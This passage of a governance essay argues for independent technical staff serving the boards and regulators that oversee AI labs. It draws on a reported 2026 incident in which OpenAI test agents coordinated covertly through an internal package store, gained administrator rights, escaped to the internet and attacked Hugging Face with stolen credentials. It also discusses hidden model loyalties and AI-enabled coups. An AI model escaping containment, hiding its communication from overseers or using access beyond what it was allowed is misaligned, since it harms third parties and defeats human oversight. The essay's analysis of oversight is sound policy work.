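# Independent technical staff for the boards and regulators that oversee AI laboratories

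## Who oversees AI laboratories, and how they learn what is happening inside

A few companies, known as frontier developers or AI laboratories, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each answers to overseers outside its management, such as a board or board committee, a trust, or a public agency. Some of these overseers can hold back a model or replace a company's directors, but they learn about the models mostly from the people they oversee. One remedy is for overseers to employ their own engineers and researchers as an independent technical staff, as civilian defence leaders and the United States Congress have done. Whether they need such a staff depends on how information travels inside a laboratory. A security failure at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left an unusually full public record of how this happens in the summer of 2026.

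### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosts internally. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work alone and without internet access. Over the following weeks they used the package store as a message board, and on 26 May one of them used it to reach the open internet. A month later agents had administrator rights over the store.

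Some employees saw parts of this. In late May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked the only route to higher privileges it knew of, and rebuilt Artifactory, which incidentally wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know the board existed or understand what the traffic between agents meant. The company restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and a new way out.

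Two days later an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the public internet. Agents used them to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and to take more credentials. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and roughly 700 in the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm, over odd use of Artifactory credentials, came on 19 July. The company connected its models to the attack on 20 July, nine days after they had first run code on Hugging Face's machines. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted how OpenAI found out. It contacted Hugging Face to have the stolen credentials revoked and heard that Hugging Face had already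 revoked them.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It has since estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times investigation, which reported that two employees had written to top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly to keep the releases on time. The newspaper based its account on messages its reporters saw and on workers who had no authority to speak to them.

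OpenAI's statements in July about its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that can halt its releases, concern the aftermath of the incident. In *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, published on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new infrastructure controls. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the review of the incident (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). There is nothing comparable about May and June. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed the public record and could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. The committee may have known and judged the risk acceptable, or it may have heard about the message board when everyone else did,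 which would be a very different failure.

### The overseers and their powers

OpenAI has two boards. A nonprofit controls the public benefit corporation that builds the models. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh a public purpose against profit. When the company announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member (OpenAI, 2024). The Decoder reported that the company made the SSC an independent body later that year under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

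The present powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee rest on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a 27 October 2025 agreement with OpenAI under which the state did not oppose the company's restructuring. On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests (paragraph 8). The committee belongs to the nonprofit, reviews safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, and holds "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions in that field (paragraph 9). It can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release (paragraph 11).

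Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation but may attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives whatever the corporation's board regularly receives, and anything more it gets on AI safety and security. So he mostly sees what management brings to the board. One team made an observation in late May that did not reach the people running the security response in July, and it would not have reached the chair this way either.

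It is also unclear how far the powers extend. Paragraph 11 mentions releases, but the model mainly responsible for the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Paragraph 9 covers development, so the approval right could extend to a training run or an internal test. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract that creates the right nor its interpretation of "safety and security".

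The committee uses its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data before a final review had, in practice, held a model back on many other occasions, and he reported no resistance from the company. Christiano joined the committee in September as its second AI researcher and explained the decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). But the committee's members are part-time directors and, as far as outsiders can see, have no staff of their own.

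Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a different arrangement. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic designed the trust to have five members who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The trustees have no stated right to approve or stop a particular model. The only right to information in Anthropic's description of the trust is notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business, which would cover a merger more readily than an unusual result in a training run.

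A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gave details from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026. The trust elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the relevant parts of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust looks to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

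Public agencies are further removed from the laboratories' work. California's Attorney General can meet senior people from OpenAI's corporation every quarter, and more often if needed. He can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions such as a change of control (paragraph 20 of the memorandum), not to examine a model or a test environment. The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models under agreements that OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* describes as voluntary. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the National Security Agency's testing under a June 2026 executive order as voluntary.

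Congress and California both acted on the Hugging Face incident after it became public. In a letter to Altman dated 31 July, Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said he looked forward to learning how companies could secure their testing environments. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, as calling the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI disputes the allegations, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* notes, and no court has ruled on them. If Bonta's count is roughly right, no public authority intervened in most of those incidents.

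### Expertise asymmetry

An expertise asymmetry exists when people doing technical work know things that those with authority over them cannot judge. Economists would treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here the overseer) depends on an agent (here the company, not an AI agent) to act on its behalf. The agent knows more about the work and chooses what to report, so the principal may not know which questions to ask. Their aims may also differ, because a laboratory has to earn revenue and compete with rivals, while its overseer is supposed to care about the public.

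A well-qualified director only partly closes this gap. Kolter can understand a technical report as well as almost anyone at OpenAI, but he still needs to receive it, time to read it, and some way to check it against the logs.

The July record also shows that information can fail to reach people even when nobody is hiding it. One team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, another team rebuilt the server in July, and the second team did not know what the first had seen. An overseer has even less direct access to the logs than either team. This is evidence against an independent technical staff as well as for one, because engineers working for the SSC might easily have missed what the company's own security leaders missed. But one important fact did not take an investigation to uncover. Someone who knew the subject could have asked, at any time that spring, whether the company's monitors were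 running on its internal cybersecurity tests. They were not, and at least two employees seem to have been worried about it.

Differing aims matter most when the danger is a few insiders misusing the technology. A handful of executives or engineers might want to give a model a hidden loyalty to themselves, or to use an unreleased one against a rival or a government. After an accident, most people inside a company have some reason to want it understood, and OpenAI did eventually publish its chronology. People misusing a model want to conceal what they are doing, and they may be the same people who brief the board. A power to stop releases does little here, since the insiders are not releasing anything. Overseers cannot count on a leak either, because fewer employees need to be involved as AI systems do more of the work. The July incident, though not a case of insider misuse, showed that a laboratory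 can run a highly capable model internally, under reduced safeguards, for weeks before outsiders learn that the model exists.

Civilian leaders face a similar problem with their armed forces. In *Supreme Command* (2002), the political scientist Eliot Cohen studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, and argued against leaving the conduct of a war to the professionals once politicians have set its goals. The leaders he admired questioned their generals repeatedly on matters of detail and expected blunt answers. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak freely but the civilian has the final word. It only works if someone on the civilian side can frame the questions. Churchill did much of this himself, but he also had a small statistical section under the physicist Frederick Lindemann, which checked the figures that government departments sent him. The SSC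 has the final word over releases, and Kolter's testimony suggests that some dialogue takes place, but the committee has no one who works full time on the questions.

### Four tests of independence

Independent technical staff are engineers and researchers whom the overseer hires, pays and directs, and who report to it first. Plenty of other arrangements sound similar, so it helps to ask four things about any of them:

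- Who hires and dismisses these people?
- Who pays them?
- Who sets their work?
- Who reads their findings first?

A company can set the work of investigators who are honest and not part of it. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident, and neither is part of OpenAI. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period starts after the sightings in late May and the alert of 27 June, when somebody might have stopped the agents. The same questions about who the investigators belong to and who sets their work apply to embedded evaluators, the outside assessors whom OpenAI began admitting to its offices that November.

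The last test is whether management reads a finding before the overseer does. Whoever reads it first can act on it, prepare a reply, ask for softer wording, or withhold it. If that is management, the overseer again sees only what management has decided to pass on.

A laboratory's money can fund an independent staff if the laboratory has no power to withhold it. Paragraph 13 of OpenAI's memorandum with California comes close to this. The corporation must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could presumably already get engineers this way. If they came on loan, however, they would still be OpenAI employees and would eventually return to managers whose work they had been checking.

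## The case for a staff of the overseers' own

A committee with the authority to halt a model's release bases its decision on a summary that company employees wrote, about tests that company employees designed and ran. Executives who want to go ahead are there to explain it. Members with doubts can ask for more information, but it comes from the same people. They can also refuse to approve the release, but that is hard when they can't say what is wrong and everyone in the room can see the drawbacks of a delay. Even if nobody lies to them, members without independent knowledge will usually approve the release, and approving what management presents will gradually become a habit.

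OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has not reached that point, since it has held models back. But it has to ask the company for data because it has no staff of its own to collect it.

The law does little to discourage directors from relying on the reports they are given. Delaware law governs OpenAI's boards and Anthropic's, and it protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Most boards need such a rule, since no director can recheck every figure. But it also means a director who accepts a poor safety report in good faith will rarely have to answer for it in court.

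One remedy is to appoint directors who know the subject, as OpenAI did with Christiano. He helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, while working at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the Commerce Department's AI centre, as TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) recounts. Few people are better placed to notice a weak test. But he is a part-time director, and rerunning a test properly can take several people weeks. He would also have to vote on his own work if he reran the test himself.

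A permanent staff would have the time and could choose its own questions. Directors mostly respond to an agenda that management has drafted, and management is unlikely to include a gap in its own monitoring. A staff engineer who read the test settings every month would find such a gap even if nobody reported it.

The same engineer could rerun the tests. Results depend heavily on details that summaries rarely include, such as the model's time limit, the tools it has and the number of attempts it gets. A small change in any of these can turn a reassuring result into a worrying one.

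A staff can also keep track of a company's promises. Much of what a company tells its overseers concerns future actions, and the directors who heard it may leave before those actions are due. In its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, OpenAI promised a review at least once a year. In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out that the text dated from April 2025, and that OpenAI had classed its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities without first writing the safeguards that the framework required at that level. OpenAI had by then said it would update the framework. The coalition could check OpenAI's conduct against the framework because the framework was public. When executives make promises in a closed meeting, overseers need someone who has the minutes and whose job is to check them later.

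Finally, staff can put their disagreement in writing. A director who has read a signed memo on why a result is unreliable can still vote for release, but cannot easily claim later that nobody raised the problem, so some directors may prefer not to receive the memo.

### The idea in corporate governance

Company boards had this problem long before AI laboratories existed. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, left the board of the airline TWA in 1972, reportedly after the company turned down his request for a staff for its outside directors (those who do not work for the company). That October, he argued in the *New York Times* that outside directors could not supervise a large company from the papers its managers chose to give them. He wanted them to form a committee of overseers that could bring in consultants and would have a small staff of experts who answered only to the board.

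American companies eventually adopted about half of what Goldberg proposed. The New York Stock Exchange required listed companies to have audit committees of independent directors from 1978. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, let those committees hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. Directors therefore got the consultants he proposed but not the staff, and consultants are of little use to directors who do not yet know what to ask.

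In *Board 3.0* (2019), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon argue that the independent, part-time directors who monitor management at public companies know too little, have too few resources and have too little at stake. By their account, these directors replaced the boards of the mid-twentieth century, which mostly advised the chief executive and were full of his colleagues and friends. Gilson and Gordon prefer the boards of companies owned by private equity firms, where directors have analysts to support them and a lot of their own money at stake. They suggest that public companies add a few such directors, put them on a committee that reviews strategy, and give it an internal office of analysts.

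The analysts would suit an AI laboratory well enough, but the financial motive would not, because the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no stake in the company by design, and SSC members may consider only OpenAI's mission. Private equity shows that a board with its own analysts can work inside an ordinary business. But its directors and managers both want the company to be worth more, so it is weaker evidence for a staff that must sometimes advise a company to earn less. OpenAI's nonprofit is not entirely free of the financial motive either, because it will receive extra shares if the corporation's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed.

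Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, applied the argument to AI laboratories in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). He looked at how warnings about dangerous capabilities were supposed to travel inside OpenAI. A Preparedness Team tested the models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case on to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders chose what to do, and the board could overrule them. But company leadership, which Caputo took to mean the chief executive, appointed the advisory group after merely consulting the board. Its members rotated every year and had no protection against dismissal. If the team saw a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on groups controlled by the chief executive for the information it needed to oversee that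 executive.

Caputo models his remedy on American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on its securities instead of asking Congress for money. Caputo would give the laboratories' safety teams similar protection against removal, have the board ratify their appointment, and give them funding that did not depend on the company's growth. This would largely solve the problems of who can dismiss these teams and who pays them. But they would still be company employees, as internal auditors are, and would still work closely with the people whose models they assess. A staff that the SSC hired itself would be more independent of the laboratory but would know less about its daily work.

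These proposals mostly address managers who are too optimistic or too hurried. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, considers the worse case in which a small group, which might include a laboratory's own executives, uses advanced AI to seize power. The group might build systems that are loyal to one leader, hide such a loyalty inside models that other people rely on, or keep the strongest capabilities to itself. The report recommends that developers audit their models for hidden loyalties and tell several independent parties what the models can do and how the company is using its computing power. It also recommends that governments build up technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, so that each can oversee the most advanced projects.

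Most of the items in that list need people who can read technical records continuously, though none is specifically a board staff. An annual audit could take months to reveal that executives were running an unreleased model for a private purpose. The paper's insistence on several independent parties also counts against relying on a single staff, whether the SSC's or another, because a group planning a coup would then have only one set of people to deceive or win over.

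### What the overseers have now

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain wrote that the SSC would need ample resources to use its powers effectively. Ten months later the coalition found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The nonprofit had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give money away. One of those hires was Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who leads the nonprofit's grants on AI resilience, so it can attract senior technical people when it looks for them.

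During the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. According to Not For Private Gain, Taylor indicated that it did not, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", and described the corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer suggests that he does not see safety as mainly the nonprofit's job. It does not prove that the nonprofit has no oversight staff, because it concerned research, which the nonprofit was never set up to do. Christiano's appointment gave the SSC another expert member, but no hiring of staff for the committee has become public since.

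The SSC would not need a new law to get its own staff. Paragraph 13 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General already entitles the nonprofit to use the corporation's people and resources, and the nonprofit decides how much it needs if the two disagree. The entitlement includes AI models, advanced research and intellectual property, with safeguards for the value of the research and intellectual property. The corporation cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. On paper, this is a strong entitlement that a staff could use to obtain the model it wanted to test and the computing power to test it.

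In practice, mostly the same people would be on both sides of such a disagreement. In September, Not For Private Gain counted Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, as the only director who did not sit on both boards. Christiano is a second, since he attends the corporation's board only as a non-voting observer. Altman sits on both, so he would help decide whether the nonprofit had asked his company for too much. The contract that puts paragraph 13 into effect is not public either. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the paragraph, which is a fair suspicion, but the corporation may never have refused a request, because the SSC may not have made one.

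Paragraph 20 lets the Attorney General hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review four kinds of event: a change in who controls the corporation, a change to its mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's rights over it, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' notice of any such event, and he can demand the information he needs for the review. These reviews call for lawyers and bankers, but the same arrangement would work just as well for engineers, because the company's side pays and the public official chooses the experts. If the paragraph had also covered serious security incidents, California could have sent its own specialists into OpenAI in July 2026 on the same terms.

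Anthropic's trustees have a weaker entitlement. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. All three helped design the trust while serving as the company's outside counsel. "Resources" could include advisers or a small staff, though they mention neither. The company may refuse requests for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. A staff that wanted to repeat a costly evaluation might therefore have to argue with the company it was checking over whether the expense was justified.

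The prospectus cover in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as an independent body of trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It does not mention advisers or staff, though a cover would not usually include that detail. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act will entitle the board's audit committee to hire advisers at the company's expense. The Act does not give that right to the trust or to the board's safety and risk committee.

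### An illustrative release review

A hypothetical board committee has a staff of five: a head who used to run model evaluations, a machine-learning engineer, a security engineer, a statistician, and an analyst who keeps the records. The company tells the committee that it wants to release a new model in three weeks.

On the first day the staff request the test plan, including any tests the company planned and then dropped, along with the full transcripts, the settings, and a list of incidents involving the model. They also ask for the model itself and enough computing power to run it. The analyst adds a list of what executives promised at the last two reviews. The material arrives on day four, and the security engineer confirms that the model the company tested is the one it intends to ship.

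The summary for directors says that in the main cybersecurity test, the model broke into a practice network in 2 of 40 attempts, or 5%. Company policy requires stronger safeguards at 10%. Without running any new tests, the statistician can see that this result cannot show that the model is below the threshold, because with only 40 attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. A director with the right training could have worked this out, but only if they had thought to check.

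The machine-learning engineer then reads the transcripts and notices that the company stopped every attempt after an hour, often while the model was still making progress. The staff run 40 more attempts with a limit of eight hours. The model succeeds in nine, or 22.5%, and the whole plausible range, about 12% to 38%, is above the threshold. The analyst finds that an executive told the committee eight months earlier that monitors would run on every internal cybersecurity test, but they were off for 11 of the company's 40 attempts.

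The draft memo goes to the committee on day 12 and to the company's evaluation team a day later for corrections. The team objects that few attackers would pay for eight hours of computing, and that the released version will have a filter that blocks requests of this kind. The staff consider the first objection weak because computing gets cheaper. The second is a good one, but the company has never tested the filter on long tasks.

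On day 15 the staff send the committee their final memo. Management has recommended release, but the staff advise waiting until the company has tested the filter, which should take about ten days. They attach the company's reply in full and set out which results would change their minds. The security engineer disagrees with the other four and adds a paragraph explaining that she thinks the filter is probably good enough for a limited release in the meantime. The directors may still side with management, but they now have two accounts of the evidence, and the minutes will record which one they chose.

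The example is a favorable one for the staff, because the company handed everything over within four days. It also omits that the five could not watch training runs and internal tests during those three weeks. A release review would not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A staff of this size would have to skip some releases to monitor anything else.

### The objection that it becomes a second management

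Executives could fairly complain that such a staff would help run the company without answering for the results. Suppose the five had recommended a particular filter, the company had installed it, and it had failed. Management and the directors could both say they had followed the staff's advice, and the staff could say, correctly, that they had no authority to decide anything. Engineers would also learn to clear their designs with the staff in advance, because that is quicker than failing a review, so after a year or two the staff would be checking work they had helped to shape.

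Caputo concedes that protected safety teams would add friction and reduce what American lawyers call "energy in the executive", roughly one person's ability to decide and act quickly. They would also take resources from work that could do a great deal of good. He regards these as the drawbacks of regulation, and thinks they are easier to justify in a laboratory than in government, because a laboratory's commercial interests can conflict with its public mission, while a president and an independent agency are both supposed to serve the public.

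Caputo's answer deals with the delay better than it deals with the blurred responsibility. The usual remedy for blurred responsibility is to limit the staff to asking questions, running tests and writing reports. Only the committee could require a change, and management would choose how to make it. This helps, but it would not be enough. Kolter's testimony shows that the SSC's requests for data held models back without any formal order, and five full-time specialists would send many more requests than a few part-time directors do. The committee could require its chair to sign any request that would hold up a release, so that someone with the authority to delay a model also takes responsibility for the delay.

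The objection applies more strongly to Caputo's design than to a separate staff, because his protected teams would still take part in the company's daily work, under managers who could not remove them. A staff outside the company that can only ask questions, run tests and write reports has much less chance to manage anything. The lines of responsibility are also unclear without such a staff, since nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the SSC had any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack.

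## The case for relying on the company's own people

Executives who oppose a separate staff can argue that the company's own employees already know most of what a board needs to hear. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this argument. Nearly everyone known to have noticed a problem before the attack on Hugging Face worked for OpenAI. An engineer new to the company would first have had to learn what normal traffic on the package store looked like.

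Employees can open a log, or ask a colleague why a test stops after an hour, without negotiating for access. Relying on existing employees also avoids giving more people access to a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Each person with access is someone a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. Existing employees also cost little, because the company already pays for their salaries and computing. People will often admit a problem they only half understand to a colleague sooner than to an inspector.

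Companies sometimes act on their own doubts even when it hurts them. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision came two months after a public disaster, when Congress was already asking questions, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves when it isn't under scrutiny. Still, it shows that a laboratory can stop a release on its own judgement.

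### Good-faith reliance

Company law assumes that directors will depend on employees. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely on others in good faith. If they rely on an outside expert rather than an employee, they must also reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

The courts have limited this protection. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, had breached their duty of care in approving its sale. They had approved it at a two-hour meeting, relying mostly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, and had seen no study of what the company was worth. Directors may rely on a report, but not blindly, and the talk hardly counted as a report.

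*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The same court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because, on the facts he alleged, the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. Directors must at least try in good faith to set up a way of learning about the risks most central to their business, which at an AI laboratory surely include what its models might do. But a good-faith attempt is enough, and directors can leave the whole system to company employees.

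### Expert directors

A director who knows the subject can ask about what a summary leaves out. The best evidence that this works at OpenAI is Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had delayed models without resistance from the company, twice by formal request and more often by asking for data. The requests for data are perhaps more impressive, because they suggest that someone on the committee could tell when the evidence was insufficient.

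How much more this shows is unclear. Nobody has disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the extra data changed anything. The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays that caused them little trouble. Kolter was also describing his own committee in a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, where evidence of effective oversight helped the company. The trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites is dated 12 May 2026, the same day an OpenAI agent left the first known note in the package store.

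The SSC has more relevant experience than most board committees. One member is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led U.S. Cyber Command (Fortune, 2025). A company that wanted a quiet board would be unlikely to choose Paul Christiano, one of the committee's best-qualified members. In his statement on joining, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, while stressing how uncertain those figures were. He thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify from outside.

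Christiano has also kept his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, announced that he would recuse himself in that role from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals apply to his government work, so he can still examine OpenAI's tests for the SSC.

This arrangement leaves the government worse off. Financial News (2026) reported that Christiano had designed and run the government's tests of leading companies' models, and that his appointment fed suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence policy. That suspicion may be unfair to him, but a public agency can no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators for evaluations.

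An expert director also needs truthful answers. During the Musk trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the lawyer asked an expert witness named Schizer to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct. The allegation remains unproven, and the jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. But a board can object to a false answer only if it discovers that the answer is false, and a director's expertise is much less help with this when the answer is plausible.

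### Internal audit

Most large companies have an internal audit team that checks how well the company manages its risks and whether the board can rely on what it is told. The team reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, and takes no part in the work it examines. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI laboratories should have such a team too, and found no public evidence that any of them had one.

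Schuett explains the role through the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The people who build the product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in fields such as security or compliance support them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, who are independent of both groups, check whether the arrangement works. For example, when the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, the head of internal audit advises the board on how far to trust that estimate.

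Auditors could start with the dangerous capabilities that the company decided not to test for. They could sit in on discussions of worrying results, because the people who run the tests have often built the model and want to see it released. They could hire outside hackers to test the company's security, and interview staff to learn whether they follow the safety framework in practice or only complete the paperwork. Schuett would also have them take reports from whistleblowers, so that an engineer could raise concerns without disclosing secrets outside the company.

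*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) later set out a practical design, starting with an audit plan that the head of audit proposes and the board approves. The plan can cover the models, the systems around them, or the company's decision-making. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it takes scarce specialists and can delay a release, and the findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the surrounding systems means checking access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. These change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills. Auditing decisions, such as who can override a refusal to release, is the cheapest.

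An overseer can find some faults without experts on frontier models. OpenAI's failure to run its monitors on certain tests, for example, was a fault in the systems around the model, and a competent IT auditor with the right access could have found it.

Gomez and colleagues consider three ways of staffing the audit team: employees, an outside firm, or an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They favour the third, because the company can keep the most sensitive material with its own people while the outsiders add credibility. They estimate that major models are released roughly 110 days apart, so three could come out between yearly audits. They therefore propose auditing some things more often than others.

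The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors. They might see only policies and organisation charts, or also incident records, staff interviews, code and live logs. More access improves their conclusions but increases the risk of a leak. Companies can reduce that risk with secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different people.

European rules already encourage this to some extent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. The companies can choose who does the assessment.

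Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Schuett wants outside auditors as well, and eventually regulation, because he thinks companies should not be left to judge their own work. In studies of other industries, internal audit is associated with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors.

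AI companies' published safety policies barely mention the idea. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' policies with 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, where a policy did not mention it at all, through 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one, up to 100% for an exemplary one. On internal audit, the companies scored as follows:

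| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Microsoft |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, xAI |
| 0% | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI |

Even Microsoft got its 50% for mentioning its general "independent internal audit", which may not examine AI risks in any depth. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its policy. Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced.

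These scores measure companies' written policies and cannot show their internal practices. Amazon and Meta certainly have internal auditors, as large listed companies do, but their AI safety policies give those auditors no role. OpenAI's result is the most striking because Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for oversight by a board committee. Its policy lets directors reverse a decision but doesn't provide for internal auditors to tell them when they should.

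### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its work, because it could never hire enough engineers to examine every part of every airliner. At Boeing, engineers called authorized representatives checked designs against the FAA's rules and approved them on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these representatives and deal with them directly, but by the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing chose them and they answered to its managers.

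Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a single sensor gave false readings, and a flight-control system called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes, and its Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

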